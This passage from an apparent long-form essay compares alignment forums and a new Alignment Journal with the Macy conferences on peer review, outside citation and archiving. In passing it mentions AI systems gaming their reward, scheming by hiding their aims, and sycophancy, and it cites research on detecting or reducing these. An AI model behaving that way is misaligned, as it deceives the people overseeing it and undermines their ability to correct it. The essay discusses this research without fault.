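A journal's editor chooses reviewers who have published on the subject, usually at least two. The author does not know who they are, so they can be frank without fear of retaliation. They can recommend that the editor reject a manuscript or demand changes, often over several rounds. Forum commenters choose themselves and may have no training in the subject. They comment after publication, so they cannot stop a bad piece from appearing. Thorstad also expects them to soften their criticism, because they have relationships with authors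 and funders to protect and know that most readers share the movement's views.

Thorstad cites two studies as evidence that referees do their job. Li and Agha (2015) found that, among projects the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2005, those with better reviewer scores led to more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers submitted to four leading economics journals later received more citations if their referees had recommended them more strongly. Thorstad also cites a survey in which 89 percent of researchers said peer review had improved their last published paper.

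These studies show that referees can pick out work that other scientists will use, but not that the work is correct. A favourable report also helps a paper into a leading journal, where more people will see and cite it. Karma has a similar weakness, since it measures what readers value. Thorstad argues more convincingly that referees improve manuscripts, and that an editor can make sure somebody qualified reads each one closely. On LessWrong, an obscure post with a serious mistake may never get a careful reader.

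Defenders of the forums can reply that journals are too slow for a field that changes every few months. Thorstad, who made his case for peer review in a blog post, grants that it is slow and sometimes arbitrary. He estimates that he spends about four hours on a blog post and four months on a paper. On a forum, readers can respond within hours, and someone a journal editor would never have thought to ask may spot an error. Many LessWrong users, like janus, also write under pseudonyms, which gives them some of the protection an anonymous referee has.

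Journals have faults too. The founders of Alignment Journal, a new publication, come partly from the forums. They complain that traditional journals are expensive and conservative and often lack knowledge of the alignment literature, and they describe reviewers at machine learning conferences as rushed and weakly motivated. But they also concede much of Thorstad's point. They consider feedback on the Alignment Forum extremely uneven, with thorough expert review often limited to the most popular work.

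### New proceedings and a new journal

Some forum users would rather improve review on the forums themselves. In January 2023, LessWrong members asked for reviews of alignment posts to help them work out what a proper alignment review would look like. Three years later, alignment posts still went through the general Review, where they competed with essays on every other subject. Another suggestion was to pay for good reviews on the two forums, because a separate journal would divide researchers' attention. LessWrong has tried this on a small scale. *Voting results for the 2022 review* reports that the organisers of that Review, which covered posts from 2022, awarded prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 reviews.

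The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, instead set up a separate publication. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, at Lighthaven in August and September 2024. *Proceedings of ILIAD* explains that the organisers wanted to bring the Alignment Forum and academia closer together, and lists cybernetics among the fields that grew faster because a journal followed an early conference. The Macy conferences are a loose precedent at best, since their Transactions were mostly edited conversation.

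The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers randomly assigned each submitting author two other papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. It was also hard to apply a consistent standard. Critics of journals usually complain of the same faults. The organisers' main worry had been getting enough submissions, but they got enough and thought the overall quality was good.

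For the second conference, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses to help people decide whether to read it. Payments came to about $850 per paper. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was little conflict. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slower.

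The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. Its planned fees are higher, roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week saved on a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the abstract. For a 20-page paper, a standard report delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. They recognise that payment might crowd out better motives or tempt editors to favour their friends, and they are prepared to drop the payments.

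The reviewer abstract would give later readers the verdict that the Macy volumes lacked. The founders argue that most journals waste their referees' work by reducing it to a decision to accept or reject. Their reviewers would argue with the author privately and anonymously, and the journal would normally publish the reviewers' names once it accepted the paper. Authors who find an abstract unacceptable may withdraw their paper, so editors will have some reason to press for milder wording. Readers will usually learn nothing about papers that aren't accepted, unless the authors publish the correspondence or a reviewer posts their criticisms.

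In September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced eight senior editors and began inviting selected authors to submit papers. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, as well as Vanessa Kosoy, whose reviews the organiser of the latest LessWrong Review had praised above all others. Thorstad would probably welcome the specialists, but he also wanted publishers to be independent, and much of the journal's money comes from funds that support AI safety.

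The editors will accept papers that are correct, advance the understanding of intelligent systems, and are the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read at that moment. They particularly want refutations and failed attempts. They will turn away most benchmark papers and evaluations of AI models, and for now they are unlikely to review work on governance. *An Alignment Journal coming soon* says the journal does not yet plan to publish replications of experiments. Jess Riedel, one of the two managing editors, worries that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal, so very speculative philosophy may also struggle to get in. Forum users will therefore still judge most posts through votes and comments.

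Outside reviewers may do some of the rest. In April 2026 The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, mainly in economics and policy, asked its team whether to evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) describes the post as a chain of numerical inferences, from slopes Ord estimated from partly redacted charts to the claim that one way of improving AI models was near its effective limit. An early error in such a chain can undermine everything after it, and readers who vote on the conclusion may never check the charts.

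### AI-written text and machine-checked proof

LessWrong requires authors to label AI-written passages, which protects a post's value as its author's testimony. A fluent paragraph used to suggest that its author had at least thought about the subject, but a language model can now produce one for somebody who hasn't.

The Alignment Journal, by contrast, plans to let authors and reviewers use language models freely but hold them responsible for the result. Its founders doubt that they could enforce a ban, and they want to use the technology themselves, for example to flag errors in a manuscript or check a reviewer's comments against the paper. They mention a commercial service that produces a report on a paper in about 30 minutes for $30 to $50. The later post that sets out these plans also surveys other tools for finding reviewers and assessing their reports.

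The two policies suit different kinds of writing. A referee judges whether an argument holds, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. A forum reader with ten minutes and no referee relies more on the author's honesty and judgment.

Readers can sometimes accept a mathematical result without having to trust its author. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Readers then need only trust that program and confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims in ordinary language. The check is the same whether the proof appears in a journal, on LessWrong or on a personal page.

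The dispute that anaguma reported shows that such a check can settle whether a proof is correct, but not whether it drew on someone else's work. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released Lean-verified proofs of results related to the fluid-flow problem. OpenAI then published a computer-checked proof for the version of the problem with an outside force. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on sessions in which he and Alpöge had used the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that those sessions could have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

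Proof assistants could help with some alignment research. Anyone who had tried to write LaVictoire's argument about cooperating programs in Lean would have found the gap that Fallenstein found months later, because Lean rejects proofs with missing steps. In a group like the Macy conferences, a proof assistant could do part of what Pitts did, even when he was absent.

But theorems are only a small share of what alignment researchers write. Lean could not check Hubinger's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, an experiment on a language model or an essay like "On green". Even a theorem may leave the most important question open. In December 2020 Alex Turner rewrote a post for the Review under the title "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs". MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are mathematical models of an agent that makes a series of choices. A proof assistant could confirm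 what follows within such a model, but researchers would still have to find out whether companies' AI systems resemble the model closely enough for the result to apply.

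## Getting cited by mainstream science

A correct result does little good if the scientists who could use it never hear of it. The usual sign that they have heard of it is an outside citation, meaning one by authors outside the community that produced the work. Readers would learn little about either the Macy volumes or the forums from a raw citation count.

### What a fair count requires

Any count of citations by mainstream science must first exclude those by insiders. "AGI Ruin" ranks first in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* with 158 links, but these all come from LessWrong, so they are not evidence that any scientist elsewhere has read the post. Identifying insiders takes some work, because a paper about alignment may come from a university group with no ties to the forums. A practical test is to check the paper's affiliations and acknowledgments for safety organisations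 and funders, though this misses people who read LessWrong on their own.

The number of items matters as well. The five Macy volumes contain 31 titled sessions, while LessWrong users wrote 5,330 posts in 2022 alone. If mainstream research cited ten of the sessions and ten of the posts, that would be about a third of the sessions and 0.2 percent of that year's posts. This comparison would be unfair to LessWrong, because many of its posts were never meant for scientists. The 2,000 or so posts on the Alignment Forum by August 2021 are a better basis. Work from the 1949 meeting has also had 77 years to collect citations, while a post from 2020 has had six, so it would be fairest to compare the first six years of each.

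If someone presents an idea at a conference or on a forum and later publishes it in a journal, colleagues will usually cite the journal. Their citations show that the idea spread, but not that the conference or forum spread it. Google Scholar's citation totals also do not separate citations by insiders from those by outsiders. Following a few contributions from one author to the next is more informative.

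### Stroud's moments and Shannon's English

John Stroud's talk at the 1949 meeting, *The Psychological Moment in Perception*, fills 25 pages of the reprinted Transactions. Stroud proposed that people perceive time in separate steps, or moments, much as a film consists of frames. Everything that reaches the senses within one moment seems simultaneous, so people perceive order only between moments. In a later version, Stroud estimated that a moment lasts between 50 and 200 milliseconds.

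Psychologists tested this. *Time and Consciousness*, a 1979 review by Block, describes an experiment that Alan Allport published in 1968. An oscilloscope repeatedly showed a line in twelve positions, one after another. When a full cycle took less than about 70 to 100 milliseconds, viewers saw all twelve lines at once. When the cycle was slightly longer than one moment, they saw a shadow move across the lines.

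The shadow's direction tested Stroud's hypothesis. If a moment has room for eleven lines, his hypothesis implies that the first moment takes in lines 1 to 11 and misses line 12. The next starts with line 12 and misses line 11, and the one after that misses line 10, so the shadow should move backwards. Allport proposed instead that the moment is a window that slides continuously. Such a window drops its oldest line whenever it takes in a new one, so the shadow should move forwards, which is what viewers saw.

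Other results were hard for either hypothesis to explain. Trained observers could tell which of two stimuli came first with 75 percent accuracy when only 20 milliseconds separated them. *What Happens in a Moment* (Elliott and Giersch, 2016) reviews experiments in which people responded to the order of events 17 milliseconds apart while reporting them as simultaneous. The broader question is still open. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* agrees that Allport's results contradict Stroud's strict version, but describes a computer model that reproduces them with discrete moments of another kind. Stroud's idea was a scientific success in an important sense, because it was precise enough for others to identify its errors.

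The Macy volume got little of the credit. Block writes that psychologists usually acknowledge Stroud as the originator of an explicit hypothesis of this kind, but cites versions from 1955 and 1967. A 2007 paper in computational neuroscience cites Stroud's *The fine structure of psychological time* (1956), a chapter in a book on information theory in psychology; the chapter is probably the same text as Block's 1955 version. Elliott and Giersch credit Stroud with the idea of moments lasting 110 milliseconds, but seem to describe it as a reinterpretation of Allport's study, which came out nineteen years after the Macy talk. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* (2020) relies on someone else's survey for Stroud's place in the history. *Time Slices* starts the Western history of discrete perception with the nineteenth-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer.

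As of early December 2026, at least five scientific works from 1979 to 2020 credit Stroud, and the true number is surely higher. But where the references identify a text, they cite the later versions, and a reader who followed them would not learn that Stroud had presented the idea to the Macy group.

Claude Shannon's contribution is a stronger example of the same point. At the seventh meeting, in March 1950, Shannon spoke on the redundancy of English, meaning the share of a text that its other letters and the habits of the language already determine. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* reached a journal six months later, on 15 September. For this article, Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time. The more often they guess right at the first attempt, the less new information each letter carries. With 26 letters and a space, a random text would carry about 4.75 bits per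 letter. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit, so about three quarters of it is redundant.

Anyone who wanted to use Shannon's estimate could cite the journal, which gave the full method and data. The Macy members benefited from hearing the work early and being able to question Shannon about it. For scientists elsewhere, the Transactions were at most a second source.

### The logit lens

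Scientists cite at least one of the forums' contributions in its original form. A GPT-type language model processes text in layers. For every token, which is a word or part of a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed grid of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's best guess at what comes next.

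In an August 2020 post, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist took the hidden state *h* after a middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix *W*, a step the model normally applies only at the end. The product *Wh* shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *interpreting GPT* calls this the logit lens and presents it as an observation from nostalgebraist's own work with GPT-2, one "which I have not seen made elsewhere".

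*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, gives the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The lens might show that C, the obvious continuation, enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and climbs to first place by the end. A researcher can then see roughly where in the process the prediction forms, as well as what the model predicts.

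*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) was the first serious test of the logit lens outside the forum, and it found limits. It credits nostalgebraist, who had reported in 2021 that the lens failed on GPT-Neo. The lens also struggled with several newer models, including BLOOM and OPT. On GPT-Neo, it favoured some tokens over others until almost the last layer. Correcting for this bias would have improved its predictions, so its scores were not the best available reading of the hidden state. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction at each layer before the unembedding matrix.

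Correcting a method takes more attention than mentioning it in passing. The lens also spread to work not particularly connected to safety. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), which studies how to change the facts a model has stored, treats it as a standard tool for measuring how much information each layer holds about a given word. *LoRA-Drop* (2026), a paper on making language models run faster, cites the post. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still teaches the method six years later, but warns that it shows only correlation, since the rest of the model may not use a prediction that is readable at layer 6.

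By early December 2026, at least seven technical works had cited or credited nostalgebraist's post, five of them from 2026. This count is again a minimum, so it can't support a ranking against Stroud. The useful difference is that people cite the post itself, which became a standard reference without being published in a journal.

### Other routes from a post to a paper

In September 2022, janus argued in the LessWrong post "Simulators" that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator. It can continue almost any text, and the characters in that text are products of the simulation. A helpful assistant is one such character, and the underlying model need not share its aims.

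A year later Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds brought the idea to readers of *Nature* in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argued that people can use everyday words such as "deceive" about a chatbot without misleading themselves if they think of it as playing a role. For example, in a guessing game where the chatbot has to choose a secret object, the model need not settle on one at the start. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the object may be different, though it will still fit all the earlier replies. The model was playing a range of characters who could have given those replies, rather than a single character with a secret.

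The article cites "Simulators", but the citation does not clearly come from outside the alignment community. Google DeepMind's page for the paper marks McDonell and Reynolds as external authors, and in *Nature* they gave their affiliation as EleutherAI, a research collective that formed online and had close links with alignment researchers. Murray Shanahan was an established academic as well as a DeepMind scientist, and the idea reached *Nature* because he wrote the article with them. Anyone who needs a reference for the idea can now cite the *Nature* article instead of the post, and many probably will, so later citations of the post will understate its influence.

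Some authors turn their own posts into papers. In July 2023 Nina Rimsky described on LessWrong how to make a model less sycophantic by changing its internal activity as it runs. The method compares the model's activity on pairs of examples that differ only in whether the answer shows a certain behaviour. Adding the average difference to the model's activity strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting that difference weakens it. Rimsky and five colleagues, including Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, published a fuller version in 2024 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences on language technology.

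*From Stories to Features* (2026) cites that version of Rimsky's work and two LessWrong posts. One is about the logit lens. The other is a March 2025 report by a Google DeepMind team of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's activity into parts that people can interpret. The team said it would make this research a lower priority. It could have submitted the report to a conference, but reviewers are often unenthusiastic about negative results, and other researchers needed to know quickly.

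Other posts that mattered a great deal to insiders contained little that outsiders could use. In the December 2023 ranking by pingbacks, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" ranked just below "AGI Ruin". It had 73 links, from posts and comments with more karma on average than those linking to "AGI Ruin". Eliezer Yudkowsky published it on April Fools' Day 2022, saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to fail with more dignity. People in the community argued about it for years. It contains no method, result or dataset, and few scientists elsewhere are likely to have cited it.

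| Contribution | First public version | Later formal version | What outside authors cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological moment | Macy talk, 1949 | Chapter, 1955 or 1956; article, 1967 | Mainly the later versions |
| Redundancy of English | Macy talk, 1950 | Journal article, 1951 | Mainly the article |
| Logit lens | LessWrong post, 2020 | None by the same author | The post |
| Simulators | LessWrong post, 2022 | *Nature* article, partly by others, 2023 | Either |
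| Steering by added activity | LessWrong posts, 2023 | Conference paper, 2024 | Mainly the paper |
| Death with dignity | LessWrong post, 2022 | None | Probably very little |

### Why posts are hard to cite

Even a scientist who wants to credit a post may do it in a way that nobody can count. *LoRA-Drop* credits the logit lens with a web address and an access date. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), on making a model refuse only certain requests, gives "2020. LessWrong" and no address. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the link in a footnote, which software that collects reference lists may overlook. A course page from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, attributes the method to "an anonymous blog post", although the post is signed "nostalgebraist", a well-known pseudonym.

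Edits to a post can also make citations ambiguous. Nostalgebraist added a section to the logit lens post soon after publishing it, and in May 2021 added a link to new experiments on other models. A reference to "nostalgebraist, 2020" does not show which version the citing author read. Journal articles seldom have this problem because corrections usually appear separately.

Much of the difficulty is technical and would be easy to fix. Journal websites include labels in each page's code that let Google Scholar read the title, author and date. Without them, Google Scholar has to infer these details. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on similar software to LessWrong, once found only about 48 of its posts in Google Scholar, some under the wrong title. LessWrong users have asked for a button that exports a correct reference, like the one on the mathematics site MathOverflow. One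 of them pointed out that a few lines of code had been enough to get a personal website indexed. Pseudonyms would still be a nuisance, though a consistent pseudonym is better than no author.

Missing metadata also distorts research about the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. They knew that safety researchers often discuss new work on LessWrong, but left out blog posts because these usually lack usable metadata. They took the ethics papers from the complete proceedings of two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they extended an existing collection by searching the websites of 35 organisations and the work of individual researchers. The study therefore cannot show how much of the field's thinking began on a forum.

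Authors can avoid most of these problems by also putting their work on arXiv, which gives it a stable reference and makes it visible to Google Scholar. In August 2022 the LessWrong user JanB published "Your posts should be on arXiv", which received 156 points and 44 comments. This became harder on 1 October 2026, when arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement, describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

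Two papers a month is enough for most researchers, but someone with twenty old posts worth preserving would now need ten months to submit them. A short post with a single observation, such as the logit lens, might also look to a moderator like the kind of thin paper arXiv wants fewer of. The limit did not reduce total submissions at first. *Times Higher Education* reported in November that they had risen to a then-record 42,152 in October.

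### Safety research at the big conferences

Tracing single posts shows how ideas spread beyond the forums, but not how far the field as a whole has entered mainstream science. The most prestigious places to publish in machine learning are usually conferences, where referees select papers much as they do for journals. A group of researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 on by three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and sort each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

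| Year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers therefore grew more than a hundredfold while the conferences grew about fourfold. The exact shares depend on how the model separated safety from related topics such as reliability, and the boundary between them is blurred. A stricter definition would lower every figure, but the definition would have to change a great deal from year to year to produce such a trend by itself.

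Growth varied widely by subject. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are on training models to behave as intended. Only 27 are on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and eight are on strategy and forecasting. Kirchner and colleagues found that work on foundations was the oldest group of research on the Alignment Forum and in the literature around it. The conferences have taken up the parts of alignment research that most resemble ordinary machine learning.

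In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller asked whether safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased decisions. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched only one set of keywords counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and those that matched both counted as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed.

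They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, linking people who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined authors from the same category. Safety and ethics researchers were also further apart than chance would suggest. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field were connected, compared with 21.5 percent with the category labels shuffled at random.

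Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was 52.9 percent in networks with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is not specific to safety and ethics. Many networks of scientists have such hubs. When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks.

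The divide looks real, though perhaps less absolute than the 83 percent figure suggests. By the study's keywords, 51 percent of the authors in the network had a mixed record. People can also read and cite each other without writing a paper together, and Roytburg and Miller say they measured social and institutional separation, not a lack of exchange of ideas. Their data come from mainstream conferences and leave out preprints and blog posts, so they show a gap between two groups that both publish at those conferences, not between the forums and science.

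Their own reference list has a small example of how credit gets lost. It cites Richard Ngo's post distinguishing three ways of framing outer and inner misalignment, but names the author as "Alignment Forum".

### The charge of insularity

Critics of AI safety are usually criticizing a close-knit group within the field rather than everyone who publishes a safety paper. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* sets out their case at length. Transformer is an AI policy publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research it describes. According to the article, many of the field's researchers, funders and company staff live in the same few places and are one another's friends and partners. This makes cooperation easy, but it may also lead them to mistake a shared opinion for a well-tested one.

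Some critics, who research language technology, complain that newcomers to interpretability do not engage with established conferences and so reinvent existing methods, as later researchers reinvented cybernetic ideas. Another group of scientists compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims, with research on ape language fifty years ago. Those researchers wanted to find language and read too much into what the apes did. The scientists argue that people who already expect AI systems to rebel may read too much into a model's behaviour in the same way.

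LessWrong's reputation also discourages citation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics thought the field "very fringe". He had earlier written on LessWrong that some established researchers considered its users ignorant and very sure of themselves. Unlike a journal, the site puts technical results beside posts about transhumanism and LessWrong itself, so a sceptical professor who follows a reference there may not look further.

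In 2023 Krueger listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Only the first is insular in the critics' sense. Training would help with the second, and the third is partly a judgment about how to spend time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that such a delay at the frontier of AI is like a three-year delay elsewhere.

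Defenders have a stronger reply now than they had in 2023, because academics no longer have to read LessWrong to encounter the field's ideas, which also spread through AI companies and ordinary conferences. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Those papers had to satisfy referees who had no obligation to the community. Nearly one in twelve papers accepted at the first two conferences of 2026 was about safety, so it is hard to call the whole subject cut off from machine learning.

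This reply has limits, because researchers who publish through companies must accept the companies' control. Transformer reports that firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what staff could publish from about 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee recalled that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. The reply also doesn't apply to subjects that the conferences barely cover, such as agent foundations. Someone who works on that subject may be as isolated as before, in a field that now looks well connected from outside.

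### Do the forums deserve the credit?

The researchers who did the conference count also searched the papers' full texts for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026, or about 16 percent. The organised safety community published far more than before, but most of the growth came from people with no detectable tie to it.

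The figures fit two explanations. The forums may have had little to do with the growth or, more favourably, the community may have succeeded so well that outsiders took over its questions, which is what a small field should hope for. The figures are a minimum, because the search covered only a fixed list of organisations and part of each text. They also don't record where a researcher first met an idea. One student at an ordinary university may have read the Alignment Forum for years and have no affiliation to declare, while another may have become interested in safety because of ChatGPT's sudden popularity.

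The research agenda also has mixed origins. Roytburg and Miller trace the concerns of AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with turning them into a technical programme. Researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published the paper on arXiv in 2016. It set out five problems, including how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to supervise it when people cannot check everything it does. Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, had helped to design the cooperating programs at MIRI's workshop three years earlier. He carried ideas between the two communities, but most scientists who took up the five problems could work from the paper alone.

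To credit a forum with an idea's success, we would want to know that the idea appeared there first, that later authors cited it or worked with the people who wrote it, and that there is some reason to think they would not soon have reached it another way. The logit lens easily meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain. The calculation is simple, and anyone with access to a model's hidden states could have tried it, though nostalgebraist knew of nobody who had. The case for "Simulators" is also good, since the *Nature* article cites it. The case is much weaker for the hundreds of conference papers on adversarial attacks, because machine learning researchers were studying such attacks before the Alignment Forum existed.

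The same conditions apply to the Macy conferences. Shannon had worked out information theory at Bell Labs and would have published on the redundancy of English even if McCulloch had not invited him. Stroud may have owed the group more, but psychologists learned of his idea mainly from what he published elsewhere. Nostalgebraist had published the logit lens only on LessWrong, so scientists who wanted to credit it had to cite the site.

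## Keeping the record readable for decades

A scientist who cites the logit lens relies on LessWrong to keep a post from 2020 online. Somebody will be able to read that post in 2090 only if at least one copy survives and can be found from a name or an old web address. The Macy volumes never disappeared, but they were hard to get hold of for about half a century. A reader in 2090 will also need some context, such as what GPT-2 was and how people used the forum.

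### From five volumes to a free PDF

The Macy Foundation published the last volume of the Transactions in 1955. Heims found surviving copies, but in March 2003 the American Society for Cybernetics wrote that the records had "never been readily accessible".

At about that time Pias published the five volumes in a collected edition with Diaphanes. Its contents list includes several aids for readers who were not at the meetings: the participants at each one, an index, and an essay by von Foerster in English and German. The original volume on the eighth meeting already had a fourteen-page appendix by the physicist Donald MacKay on the vocabulary of information theory, including a glossary. Readers in the 1950s needed it because the terms were new, and historians can now use it to learn what the speakers meant by them.

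Diaphanes reissued the Transactions in English in March 2016, according to Leuphana University's record of the book. In December 2019 the website Monoskop posted a 5-megabyte PDF that anyone can download. The Leuphana and Monoskop pages both repeat the publisher's mistaken claim, printed on the back cover, that the book contains transcripts of all ten meetings.

Historians depend on personal papers for the meetings that nobody transcribed. The American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia keeps McCulloch's papers, the Library of Congress has Mead's, MIT has Wiener's, and the University of California, Santa Cruz has Bateson's. These institutions catalogue the papers and do not need the Macy Foundation's money to keep them.

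### The cyberneticians' online conference

The computer conference that cyberneticians joined in the late 1970s had no such protection. It ran on the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), which the New Jersey Institute of Technology put online in 1976. Users typed messages at terminals connected by telephone to a computer, which stored the messages until others logged in. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a website about cybernetics and systems theory, Umpleby moderated the conference on general systems theory between 1977 and 1980. About sixty scientists in the United States, Canada and Europe took part.

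The National Science Foundation paid for several groups to use EIES, and the sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz studied them for the foundation. In *The impact of a computerized conferencing system on scientific research communities*, Hiltz (1981) described the conferences as building up "a permanent transcript" of a discussion. One user listed access to a conference's entire history among the system's most valuable features.

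Hiltz also worked out why scientists could not stay on EIES once the grants ended. In 1981 it cost $75 a month, plus about $5 an hour for the network connection, so 10 to 20 hours of use a month cost each person $125 to $175. The median user would have been willing to pay $3.50 an hour out of pocket, less than the connection alone cost. One scientist complained of losing access just as the benefits were becoming clear.

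The system outlasted the grants. The Christian Science Monitor's *What does m27590 know that you should know?* reported in December 1980 that EIES was self-sufficient. According to Hiltz, most of the users who paid their own way came from industry or government. NJIT closed EIES in 2000, and nobody has found the original program, which was written in Fortran. A former student employee told NJIT that many people involved wished they had printed, downloaded or "somehow saved that history".

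Hiltz found that only a few users threw their printouts away, and that users most often filed them by conference or group. Many had printed on long rolls of thermal paper, which tends to fade. The Computer History Museum's *Online conferences* is a set of printouts from 1979 to 1989, mostly from public conferences on EIES. The museum's description lists politics and the operating system UNIX among the subjects, but not systems theory. If any of the sixty scientists' messages survive, they are probably in a participant's own files.

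Other traces of EIES survive because somebody put them into a report. *Research Options and Imperatives* (Turoff, Enslow and colleagues, 1978) presents the results of a workshop held on the system. Hiltz's study quotes from a public conference about computers and family life, in which one user feared that the new medium would add to the strain television had already put on families. NJIT's library still offers both reports. A printout needs no special software, whereas someone who found an old EIES tape might have to reconstruct the lost program to make sense of it.

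### Who pays for the forums

Lightcone Infrastructure runs the servers for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and both depend on its fundraising. In a December 2025 appeal, Lightcone said it needed about $2 million to keep going through 2026. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promise of more, it expected to shut down and start selling its Berkeley campus. It promised to make sure that LessWrong's content "somehow ends up in a fine place", but named no institution that had agreed to take it.

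Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, one of the pages where people could donate, showed $1,457,155 by June 2026. That is just above the threshold, though Lightcone may have received more through other channels. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, Lightcone was still running LessWrong in November 2026 and had opened a platform to help donors coordinate their grants.

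Lightcone used to have more support from foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The rest was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. By late 2025 the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, appeared to have ruled out further grants to Lightcone. Advertising could not replace this funding, since Lightcone estimated that ads would bring in about $40,000 a year.

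Keeping old posts readable costs much less than running an active forum. For 2025, Lightcone budgeted about $120,000 for LessWrong's hosting and for software subscriptions, compared with $1.4 million for six core staff, who also work on other projects. A frozen site with no new posts, moderation or voting would presumably cost even less. Giving sixty scientists access to EIES for 10 to 20 hours a month would have cost between $90,000 and $126,000 a year at 1981 prices, about as much as Lightcone now budgets to serve LessWrong's millions of visitors.

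LessWrong has also survived neglect. Lightcone Infrastructure describes the site as largely unmaintained from about 2012, but the old posts were still there when rebuilding began in 2017. The next period of neglect could last longer, and somebody would have to pay the hosting bill throughout.

### Copies on other computers

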